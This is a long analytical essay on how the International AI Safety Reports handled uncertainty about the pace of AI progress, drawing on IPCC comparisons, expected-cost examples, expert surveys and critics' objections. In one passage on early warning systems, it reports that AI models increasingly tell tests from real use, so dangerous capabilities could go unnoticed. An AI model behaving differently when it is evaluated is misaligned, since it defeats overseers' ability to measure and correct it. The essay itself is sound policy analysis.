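Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in the journal Nature in May 2001 that policymakers couldn't judge how dangerous climate change was without knowing whether 5.8 °C was a serious possibility or a remote one. If the experts didn't estimate the probabilities, people who knew less would guess them. Some readers might assume that every temperature in the range was equally likely, although more combinations of scenarios and climate models lead to the middle than to the ends.

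Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both helped write the scenarios, replied in Nature that July. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, which aren't available for scenarios about society because the twenty-first century happens only once. Population, income, technology and policy also influence each other, so researchers can't estimate their probabilities separately and multiply them. They feared that presenting expert opinions as probabilities would hide how uncertain the future was.

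Both arguments apply to AI. Schneider's concern fits the 2026 edition closely, because a hurried reader who sees four scenarios side by side may assign each a 25% probability. A 25% chance of a complete stall is probably more than the OECD's arguments support. Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection applies because AI progress depends on investment and regulation, and no experiment can measure how often investors lose confidence.

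The IPCC usually avoids much of this conflict by taking an emissions scenario as given, without assigning it a probability, and then estimating how likely different amounts of warming would be under it. In 2021, for instance, it judged that in an intermediate emissions scenario the world would very likely be 2.1 to 3.5 °C warmer at the end of the century than in the late nineteenth century.

The AI scenarios don't separate human decisions about what goes into AI development from how much those inputs improve AI. Progress could stall because investors stop paying for larger training runs, or because larger runs stop producing better models. It is as if the IPCC had a scenario called "four degrees of warming" and left open whether high emissions or an unusually sensitive climate had caused it.

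An AI report that followed the IPCC more closely would first specify its assumptions about inputs. According to Bengio and colleagues, training compute for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year. The writers could have assumed that this growth would continue until 2030, then asked experts how likely AI would be to complete a month of professional work on its own. The experts wouldn't have to predict what investors or governments will do, which Grübler and Nakicenovic thought probabilities couldn't capture.

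Assigning probabilities to scenarios would be harder for AI than for the climate. Climate scientists understand the basic physics of warming, and they have more than a century of temperature records to test their models against. AI researchers' scaling laws don't show when a model will acquire a specific ability, so any probabilities would rest much more on judgement.

The IPCC's 2013 report declined to give a best estimate of how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled, because different lines of evidence disagreed. But it still judged that the warming was likely to be between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, and very unlikely to be above 6 °C. The International AI Safety Report could similarly have declined to say which pace of AI progress was most likely, and still said whether a complete stall or a dramatic acceleration was unlikely.

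### The evidence dilemma

The lack of probabilities for the scenarios matters because policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which they must either act early on limited evidence or wait for stronger evidence and risk acting too late. The 2025 International AI Safety Report describes this dilemma most fully.

The International AI Safety Report's example of a risk that emerged too quickly for a slow response is students using AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. A university that commissioned a two-year study when it noticed the first cases would have received the results after cheating had become widespread. Acting early is also risky because the measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, and the 2026 edition adds that ineffective measures can become entrenched. A bad early rule may do damage for years because organisations build their procedures around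 it and resist changing it.

The dilemma is more serious the faster AI improves. If progress is slow, researchers have time to study each new risk before the next one appears, so waiting does little harm, but if it is very fast, the damage may happen before researchers have evidence of the risk. The International AI Safety Report describes this dilemma without saying how likely fast progress is.

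The International AI Safety Report mentions a partial solution. Companies and governments are developing early warning systems and risk management frameworks, some of which require specific protective measures when new evidence of a risk appears. Others require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. With a good enough warning system, a government can prepare its response now and use it when the warning comes, without having to predict when a dangerous capability will arrive.

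### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A government can introduce a safety measure now or wait for more evidence. Acting early costs 10 units however fast AI improves, while the cost of waiting depends on the pace:

| | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act early | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 15 | 100 |

Suppose that steady progress has a 40% chance, and call the chance of fast progress *p*. Slow progress has the remaining probability, but waiting costs nothing in that case. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

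0.4 × 15 + *p* × 100 = 6 + 100*p*.

This is more than 10 when *p* is above 4%, so the government should act early if it thinks fast progress is more than 4% likely. If *p* is only slightly above 4%, though, it would regret that decision more than half the time.

The threshold depends on how bad it is to be unprepared. If the loss from waiting in the fast case is only 25, the expected loss from waiting is 6 + 25*p*, and acting early is better only when *p* is above 16%. An official who believes that fast progress has a 10% chance should therefore act early under the earlier, higher figure but wait under this one.

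The same table can be used for Ana and Ben, the two invented experts from the discussion of the 2024 report. In all three sets of their numbers, steady progress (the middle pace) has a 15% chance, and only the chances of the other two paces differ. With this lower chance of steady progress, the threshold for fast progress rises to 7.75% if the loss from waiting in the fast case is 100, and to 31% if the loss is 25.

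| | Chance of fast progress | Expected cost of waiting (100 if fast) | Expected cost of waiting (25 if fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 7.25: wait | 3.5: wait |
| Ben, version 1 | 10% | 12.25: act | 4.75: wait |
| Ben, version 2 | 80% | 82.25: act | 22.25: act |

In the first cost column, Ana and the first Ben should choose differently even though their forecasts are close. The two Bens should make the same choice, despite being 70 percentage points apart. The size of a disagreement between experts is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters. It matters when it puts them on different sides of the threshold, and that also depends on the costs.

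A government that refuses to use probabilities could choose the option with the smallest worst-case cost. Acting early never costs more than 10, while waiting could cost 100, so this rule favours acting. But it would favour acting even if the chance of fast progress were one in a million, and an official who could imagine a bad enough outcome could use it to justify almost any precaution.

Bengio's team come close to this kind of reasoning once, in the interim report's conclusion, where they appeal to the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that governments shouldn't wait for certainty before guarding against serious harm. They use it to argue for building consensus and for putting resources into understanding and addressing the risks. Research and discussion are fairly cheap, so the argument is reasonable even if fast progress is unlikely, though it would be much weaker if used to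 justify shutting down an industry.

An early warning system adds a third option. Suppose it costs 1 unit to run and always gives the government enough time to introduce the measure. The government then pays 1 if progress is slow and 11 if it is steady or fast. If steady progress again has a 40% chance, the expected cost is 5 + 10*p*. That is always less than the cost of waiting without a warning system, and it is less than the cost of acting early if fast progress is less than 50% likely. The government should therefore build the system whether it thinks fast progress is 5% or 45% likely, so it would have little need for a better forecast.

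The result changes if the warning comes too late when progress is fast. Fast progress then costs the government 101, the expected cost rises to 5 + 100*p*, and acting early is better if fast progress is more than 5% likely. This failure is realistic because Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so developers could release a model without noticing a dangerous capability. A government with less reliable warnings therefore has more need to know how likely fast progress is.

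### When a government needs the probabilities

Scenarios are enough when the same choice is best, or close to best, in all of them. For example, measuring what new models can do gives governments a warning if progress is fast, and if it stalls, the measurements show that expensive precautions may be unnecessary. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend continuing to invest in innovation whatever one believes about timelines. They think policymakers can adjust workforce policy as job losses and other effects appear.

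Scenarios can also be enough when a government can start small and expand later. In such cases, the RAND researchers recommend deciding in advance which events should trigger a change of plan. For example, they suggest that governments reconsider plans based on slow progress if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own. A plan with such a trigger doesn't depend on any one scenario being correct.

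The probabilities matter when a measure is expensive, hard to reverse and slow to take effect. A computer chip factory, for example, typically takes three to five years to build. A government that wants one by 2030 to supply its own AI industry can't wait until 2029 to see which scenario comes true. The factory may be a very good investment if progress continues and demand for chips keeps growing, but if progress stalls, the country may have spent billions on capacity that nobody needs. The four scenarios help officials see both outcomes, but aren't enough to decide whether to build.

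A government may not need a precise forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. Officials can first use the costs to work out how high the probability must be to justify acting, then ask experts only whether they think it is above or below that threshold. If the threshold is 4%, an expert who says 10% and one who says 60% give the same practical advice.

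## Surveys that put numbers on expert disagreement

An official can compare experts' views with a threshold only if somebody has asked the experts for numbers. Several research groups have done so, and one released its results before Bengio's interim report came out in May 2024.

### Machine-learning authors in 2023

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. They estimated when machines working without human help would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming no major disruption to science. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, the median date mentioned in the previous section.

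The researchers also forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. The survey paper doesn't fully explain the gap. One possible reason is that only the question about tasks included the assumption about disruption. Another is that respondents considered several specific jobs before they answered the question about occupations. Sarma and colleagues report that different framings can move the estimate by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

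The date of 2047 also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers and then merged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, so researchers with strong views about AI's future may be overrepresented.

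The survey's main weakness for a government interested in pace is that it gives only a date for a distant milestone. Someone who expects steady progress until 2047 and someone who expects a long stall followed by a breakthrough in 2046 would give the same answer.

### Whether scaling is enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked about scaling, which the first two editions placed at the centre of the disagreement. It published answers from 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics, in a March 2025 report. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

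This suggests that the sceptics were a clear majority, at least in this group, whereas the safety reports mention only "some" experts on each side. But the optimists in those reports expected scaling to work in combination with moderate new ideas, so they could also answer "unlikely" if they took "current approaches" to exclude new ideas. The question also has no date, and someone who thinks scaling will never produce AGI may still expect very fast progress until 2030. People chose whether to respond, and relatively few respondents worked at the companies that train the largest models.

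### LEAP's three scenarios

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) comes closest to measuring the expert disagreement that the safety reports describe. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 to question the same people repeatedly over at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results, from 339 experts. The experts included highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers, and forecasts differed little between these groups.

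The panelists considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
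- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in days or weeks and write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

In their summary, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress a 23% chance, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

The slow scenario still includes some progress. The summary describes it as a plateau close to current capabilities, but it has robots unloading dishwashers in people's homes, which they were not doing in 2025. A panelist who expected a complete stall had to count it as "slow", as an expert reading the 2024 safety report would have had to. The 28% therefore doesn't measure how likely the panel thought a stall was.

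### Are the percentages probabilities?

The more serious dispute is about what the 23% measures. The question asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030 as "best matching the general level of AI progress". Critics noticed in November 2025 that this asks for a share of votes, not a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

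Ana, the invented expert from earlier sections, gives rapid progress a 5% chance. Suppose she thinks that 90% of panelists would recognise it if it happened, and that 10% would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. On average, she should then expect this share of panelists to choose it:

0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 10% = 14%.

Another expert might be certain that progress won't be rapid, but expect 14% of the panel to call it rapid. Both experts should answer 14%, although Ana's probability of rapid progress is 5% and the other expert's is zero. Under Ana's assumptions about the panel, an answer of 23% corresponds to a probability of about 16%. Other assumptions would give a different probability, and nobody asked the panelists for theirs.

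The organisers chose this wording because people in 2030 may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count how many panelists say it was. That count makes it possible to score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. One author also argued that a panel's collective judgement deserves more trust than any individual's, and that the white paper's main findings are based on many other questions.

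They nevertheless accepted the criticism of how they had reported the answers. The corrected text says the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. But the correction couldn't change how people had understood the question, and at least one panelist admitted giving a probability. The 23% probably mixes predicted vote shares with probabilities. It is still reasonable evidence that the panel considered rapid progress unlikely but took it seriously.

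Critics also objected that the "slow" scenario was itself ambitious and could have made the faster ones seem more normal. The organisers replied that "best matching" allows for progress slower than the slow scenario. That answers the complaint about missing options, but only a test with different scenarios could show whether the scenarios influenced people's judgement.

### A survey that did ask for probabilities

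*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used very similar scenarios in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Participants gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario to be the best match. The measure still depends on a panel's judgement, but it avoids the confusion with vote shares.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
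|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (predicted share of panelists) | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The survey's final sample had 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations (classed as AI experts), 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions), and 401 members of the public. Its main weakness is who took part. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but the survey took about eight hours and only 147 finished it. Economists are also better placed to predict AI's effect on wages than whether AI will be able to load a dishwasher.

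Individual answers varied widely around the averages. A quarter of the AI experts gave slow progress a chance of 16.5% or less, while another quarter gave it 60% or more. They were much closer together on rapid progress, with the middle half of answers between 5% and 20%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether progress would be slow or moderate. Of the two invented pairs, this group looks more like Ana and the first Ben, who gave extremely rapid progress a 10% chance, than like Ana and the second Ben, who gave it 80%.

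Karger and colleagues also found that experts' long-run economic forecasts differed mainly because the experts disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how soon such AI would exist.

### Disagreement between experts and uncertainty within them

An average of 50% can mean that experts are unsure or that they disagree. If ten experts each estimate the probability that progress will be fast, the average is 50% when all ten say 50%, and also when five say 90% and five say 10%.

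Statisticians can separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty by dividing the total variance into two parts. The variance of the experts' probabilities measures disagreement. For an expert who gives a probability *p*, uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

| | Average forecast | Disagreement between experts | Average uncertainty within experts | Total |
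|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split group | 50% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Unsure group | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A government should respond to these groups differently. It could ask the split group what they disagree about and check which half has made better predictions about AI so far. The unsure group has no disagreement to settle, so the government would do better to pay for new evidence or choose plans that work either way.

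On the LEAP questions that let people express their uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attributed 51% of the variation to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. One question was what share of American working hours AI would assist in 2030. The middle half of the experts' best guesses ran from 9% to 30%, and a typical expert's own middle range was almost as wide, from 9% to 28%.

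In the written explanations, one panelist called the rapid scenario "unhinged", while another saw wide consensus that AI was evolving rapidly. A third described feeling "ambivalence" between the view that AI is overhyped and the view that people underrate machine intelligence.

The safety reports mainly describe disagreement between experts, as their usual phrase, "experts disagree", suggests. The 2026 edition's four plausible scenarios also express the uncertainty of the writers or of the field as a whole. Roughly half of the variation LEAP measured came from experts' own uncertainty, but none of the editions shows how unsure individual experts are about the pace. Readers are therefore likely to imagine something like the split group, with confident people on each side.

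### Newer results from 2026

In April and May 2026, LEAP's organisers asked about AGI. They defined it as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

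Those dates apply only if most LEAP panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying the probability for each date by 80% gives a rough unconditional forecast of a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. By this estimate, the chance of AGI passes 50% somewhat after 2050.

Many panelists in the same survey rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 twice, nine months apart, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. That is a small change given how much AI improved in that period, though AI's impact depends on how people use it as well as on how capable it becomes.

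In LEAP's next survey, in May and June, experts estimated the chance that by 2100 an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put this at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). A report could use such estimates without deciding how likely each scenario is, much as the IPCC does with emissions. The experts also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such restrictions could slow progress.

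In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on another survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This measures what researchers want, and someone can want slower progress precisely because they expect it to be fast.

### How the forecasts have done so far

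Most forecasts that people can already check were too low. In the first LEAP survey, the median expert expected AI to solve 75% of FrontierMath problems by the end of 2030, and only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more. AI reached 94% in September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

Todd also describes a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. AI solved one of these, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

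Todd, a LEAP panelist, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that experts did somewhat better, and that mainly AI company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. In Todd's view, most people were right to expect little effect on economic growth and employment by now. The errors are largest in mathematics and programming, so they are weaker evidence that the same experts are wrong about robots or about AI's ability to run a project with vague goals.

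Short-term accuracy may not show whose long-term view is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. Two experts can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter for the wider economy.

### Individual forecasts in November 2026

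Some prominent forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner than they did. On 13 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Largely because of AI's progress in mathematics, Patel now expects it to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

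The researcher Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself rapidly enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. That scenario is close to what Patel expects, though a little earlier, so Erdil disagrees with Patel but is also quite unsure.

At the fast end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They roughly mean AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their updated forecasts relied heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from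 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. They published quickly and warned that their modelling could contain errors.

These are the views of a few people who follow AI closely and write about it in public, so they can't show where the field stands. Headlines can blur the difference between the two. The full title of *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), an article for the defence news site Defense One, continues "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". "May" is as weak here as "possible" was in the interim report.

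### Was opinion as wide as the range?

The survey respondents' views covered about the same range as the safety reports, but gave more weight to slow and moderate progress. On average, every group gave each of the three scenarios more than a 10% chance, so the writers were right to include both ends of the range. The economists and LEAP's experts considered moderate progress most likely, while the superforecasters leaned slightly towards slow progress. Every group considered rapid progress least likely. A safety report that included these figures could have shown governments that most experts took rapid progress seriously but did not expect it.

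The figures don't translate directly into probabilities for the 2026 edition's four scenarios. The surveys had no separate option for a stall, and their rapid scenario is more demanding than the OECD's acceleration scenario. It includes robots that can help in any home or factory, whereas robots in the OECD's scenario still mostly lag behind people, so experts might have given the OECD's version a higher probability. They also answered before most of the mathematical results of 2026, which changed at least some people's minds.

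The 2024 interim report and the 2025 edition cite no survey where they state the range of expert views on pace, although AI Impacts had released its survey results about four months before the interim report. The 2026 edition uses the Forecasting Research Institute's work, including LEAP's forecast for FrontierMath, which AI surpassed within seven months of publication. It gives no probabilities for the overall pace of progress, so it omits LEAP's figures for slow and rapid progress. The omission may have been prudent, because LEAP's organisers corrected their account of those figures only about two months before the edition came out.

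## Objections that the framing was too alarmist or too noncommittal

Few people seem to have objected that the report's range of possible paces frightens governments by asking them to take extraordinary futures seriously, or that it is uninformative because it covers almost everything. Most critics wrote about the tone, scope or usefulness of the whole report, and some wrote about AI progress without mentioning the report. Their arguments are still relevant to how the report framed the pace of progress, but applying them usually requires an extra assumption.

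In a Carnegie paper of August 2024, Pouget and colleagues called the interim report "sober yet prudent" and praised it for acknowledging uncertainty and debate. They also listed its limitations: it covered only advanced general-purpose AI, discussed risks and not benefits, involved mostly high-income countries, and relied on published sources. None of these limitations relates to the pace of AI progress. They noted that the UK had set the procedures unilaterally and given the Chair, Bengio, full editorial control, but they did not argue that his own expectations had shaped the passages on pace.

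Other early readers repeated the range without objecting to it. Okolo (2024), in *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems*, listed the three paces without comment and concentrated on bias and global inequality, the subjects Okolo had worked on for the interim report. *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*, a summary by the industry body techUK, attributes the absence of "confident or conclusive views" to a lack of scientific consensus and does not criticize it. But it says some experts think a slowdown "most likely" and others think extremely rapid progress "possible", where the interim report had "by far most likely" and "possible or likely". The paraphrase dropped the stronger wording of each view, and with it most of the evidence that the experts disagreed.

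Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, responded at length to the first full report. Dobbe works in system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for hazards in a whole system, including the people and organisations that run it. Dobbe lists broad disagreement about future progress among the report's main conclusions without objecting to how it was presented, but criticises the report for treating safety too much as a technical property of AI models. If Dobbe is right, the pace of progress is a poor guide to danger, because a hospital that doesn't check a model's output can harm patients even when the model hasn't improved for years. That would be a reason to give pace less prominence, whether progress turns out to be fast or slow. Dobbe later served as an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition.

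### Seoighe's objection to the tone

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member of the Expert Advisory Panel, made the best-known complaint that the series was too alarmist. His entry in the annex to Bengio's interim report calls the general tone "excessively negative". The argument has three steps:

1. The report says that AI's future is not predetermined, but its language could suggest that the outlook for humanity is bleak whatever people do.
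2. Policymakers who get this impression may respond less to the report.
3. The report could therefore have less effect on policy than it should.

One reply to Seoighe is that the International AI Safety Report mentions a slowdown as well as very fast progress, allows for very good outcomes as well as very bad ones, and states that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable". He had already granted that the report makes this last point but thought the rest of its language could outweigh it, so repeating the sentence doesn't answer him.

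A better reply is that governments had asked for an assessment of risks. An aircraft accident investigation is also mostly about things going wrong, and readers don't conclude from it that most flights crash. Seoighe later described the task similarly, telling Silicon Republic in January 2025 that the focus was on "what can go wrong". This reply defends the choice of subject but not all of the wording, and a reader who skips the paragraph on scope could still get the impression he feared.

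Seoighe's objection concerned tone, not pace. When he discussed pace in the interview, he treated the disagreement as real. He said the hard part was working out how quickly the big developments would come, and that much of the disagreement had been about how far and how soon the risks would appear. Some people thought humanity might lose control of AI fairly soon, while others thought this could be decades away. Seoighe doubted that exponential growth could continue for long at its current rate, since AI would soon need more power than the planet can produce, but he expected further disruptions like DeepSeek's cheap model. None of this suggests that he wanted the report to omit the fast end of the range.

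A critic could still object to the tone of the three labels, because two of them, "rapid" and "extremely rapid", sound fast and only one sounds slow. An official who knew nothing else and gave each label equal probability would put the chance of at least rapid progress at two-thirds. With the four scenarios of 2026, the same official would put the chance of progress at the current pace or faster at only one-half.

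This criticism is fair about the wording but weaker about the substance. If "rapid" meant roughly the recent pace, as seems likely, the three labels describe progress that is slower than the recent trend, in line with it and faster than it. The strongest phrase in the 2024 highlights, "by far most likely", is also applied to the slow end of this range and never to extremely rapid progress.

### LeCun and the limits of language models

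Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, is probably the most prominent sceptic of the methods behind recent progress. At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he described people who think scaling large language models will lead to superintelligence as "LLM pilled", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He said there was "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through such models. He also thought competition had made the industry too uniform, with every company hiring the same engineers and chasing the same benchmarks, so nobody could risk trying something different.

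LeCun was talking about the industry and not about the safety report. To turn his view into an objection to the range, a critic would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. Extremely rapid progress means reaching human-level AI soon.
2. Developers are relying on large language models to get there.
3. Large language models can't get there.
4. The writers were therefore wrong to present extremely rapid progress as a serious possibility.

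The first premise doesn't fit the 2024 and 2025 editions, which never tied the fastest pace to human-level AI. LeCun's position also allows for fast progress of other kinds. In the discussion covered by Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he said that language models are a dead end only for people who want human-level AI or superintelligence. At VivaTech he accepted that they are useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding. Someone who agrees with him could expect AI to improve extremely rapidly at programming without reaching human level overall.

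The first premise fits the 2026 edition's acceleration scenario much better, but the second premise is doubtful there. That scenario includes major algorithmic breakthroughs, one of which might be the kind of alternative LeCun wants companies to pursue. On the third premise, the early editions gave the sceptics' case about as much space as the optimists'. AI's mathematical results in 2026 have made a confident version of the sceptics' case harder to defend, though they don't show that language models can learn to cope with the physical world.

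### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, object to alarm about AI because they see it as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, according to a notice about their April 2025 essay (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They don't mean that its impact will be small. They reject both utopian and dystopian pictures of AI, which they think tend to treat it as something like "a separate species".

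AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group of forecasters, disputes what it describes as its opponents' claims that AI progress has strict "speed limits" and that advanced AI would spread slowly once it existed.

If the limits on the speed of AI progress are real, extremely rapid progress can't happen, and including it in the range of possibilities was alarmist. But the International AI Safety Report would have needed good evidence for those limits before excluding such progress, and the serious dispute about them is a reason to include it.

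The claim about slow spread is compatible with the range, but it implies that the range matters less than it seems to, because people feel most of AI's effects only when organisations start using it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give some evidence for this. Medical AI systems that diagnose as accurately as people in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training of doctors. Software developers, by contrast, widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of their release. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether such delays will shrink, and warn that policies designed for fast adoption may be premature, while those that assume slow adoption may be too weak.

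Slow adoption is much more reassuring about some risks than others. A hospital has to wait for a regulator before it can replace a radiologist with AI, but a criminal can use AI for a cyberattack without waiting for approval. An official could therefore reasonably add a few years to the fastest timelines in the range when planning for job losses, but not when planning for cyberattacks.

Ali (2025), in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, quotes Kapoor complaining that the wider debate had shifted from evidence-based safety towards speculation and existential risk. Kapoor exempted the report from this criticism. He regarded it as an important evidence-based overview and valued it for bringing together experts with "wildly different opinions". He said that "even laying out where experts disagree is quite helpful", because those are often the areas that need more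 research.

He was hardly neutral, having led the 2025 edition's section on open models. But both critics kept contributing. Narayanan was a senior adviser in 2024 and again in 2026, and Kapoor, already a contributor in 2025, was in the writing group for the 2026 edition. The informal reviewers in 2026 included Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters who now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A draft that had to satisfy readers who disagreed this much was likely to contain a wide range. That may be a weakness if the writers were looking for wording nobody would reject, or a strength if they were recording a real disagreement.

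### The American decision in 2026

The United States had a panel member from the Commerce Department in 2024 but declined to back the 2026 edition. Someone might cite this as a sign that a major government found the report too alarmist.

That inference depends on the reason for the decision, and the US government has not given one. The Commerce Department did not answer a journalist's question about it, and Bengio confirmed the decision without explaining it. The decision may have had nothing to do with the report's content. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. It had also told a UN Security Council debate that it opposed all multilateral initiatives on AI governance, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

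US Vice President J.D. Vance said in a speech in Paris in February 2025 that restricting AI's development would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". The speech shows hostility to restrictions, but the safety report recommends none, and the speech came a year before the decision. Even in light of the speech, then, the decision is not evidence for the objection, and it is even weaker evidence about the passages on pace.

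### Knott's complaint and the missing critics

The nearest thing to a published complaint that the report was too noncommittal is *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, a set of lecture slides by Knott from New Zealand. Knott praises the science but concludes that the report "misses opportunities to give governments concrete advice". The report says that evaluators need expertise, resources and access to information, and Knott wants it to ask for the laws and institutions to provide them. The slides also suggest that governments could enforce transparency laws and fund their enforcement agencies better.

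Knott's complaint is about policy. Knott quotes the report's wording on slow, rapid and extremely rapid advances and mentions the Chair's late note on o3, but does not ask for a forecast. The reply is that the report's mandate forbids recommendations.

Knott, however, questions the link between pace and preparation. The 2025 edition presents sudden progress as a particular problem for governments that must decide whether to act before the evidence is available. Knott thinks all risks are better managed in advance and isn't sure sudden ones are special. On that view, a government should prepare whatever the pace, and a vague range does little harm. The view probably goes too far, because preparation costs money and slow progress gives governments more time to learn which measures work. But it helps explain why someone could want a much more definite report without caring about a timeline.

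No safety researcher, forecaster or scholar of scientific assessments seems to have published a critique of the range for committing to too little. The Carnegie authors were more worried about governments diluting judgements of likelihood than about scientists failing to provide them. Schneider's 2001 complaint about climate scenarios is the closest argument from an assessment scholar, and it was about a different report. The objection still deserves an answer, because it is the one that many readers of the range would probably think of first:

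1. A scientific assessment helps governments by narrowing down what they should expect.
2. A range from slow to extremely rapid excludes almost nothing.
3. The assessment therefore gives governments almost no help with pace.

### What would have contradicted the range?

One way to test the second premise is to imagine different ways AI might develop and check whether each would fall outside the range. The table uses the most natural reading of the labels and scenarios.

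| Outcome | 2024 and 2025 labels | 2026 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| The best available AI gets worse | Outside | Outside |
| AI doesn't improve at all | "Slow" | "Stalls" |
| AI improves at half its recent pace | "Slow" or "rapid" | "Slows" |
| AI improves at its recent pace | "Rapid" | "Continues" |
| AI matches people at cognitive tasks by 2030, but robots mostly lag behind | "Extremely rapid" | "Accelerates" |
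| AI and robots outperform people at nearly everything by 2028 | "Extremely rapid" | Beyond "accelerates" |

The premise is largely accurate for the first two editions. Their range of scenarios clearly excluded only a decline in capabilities, which would probably require a war or a very strict ban. The 2026 scenarios exclude somewhat more, because they describe what AI can do and give a date.

Even an outcome outside the scenarios would not strictly prove the 2026 edition wrong, because it never claimed that its scenarios covered every possible future. The 2024 sentence is even harder to disprove, because it describes what experts consider possible. It would be false only if experts did not hold those views, and later developments in AI could not show that.

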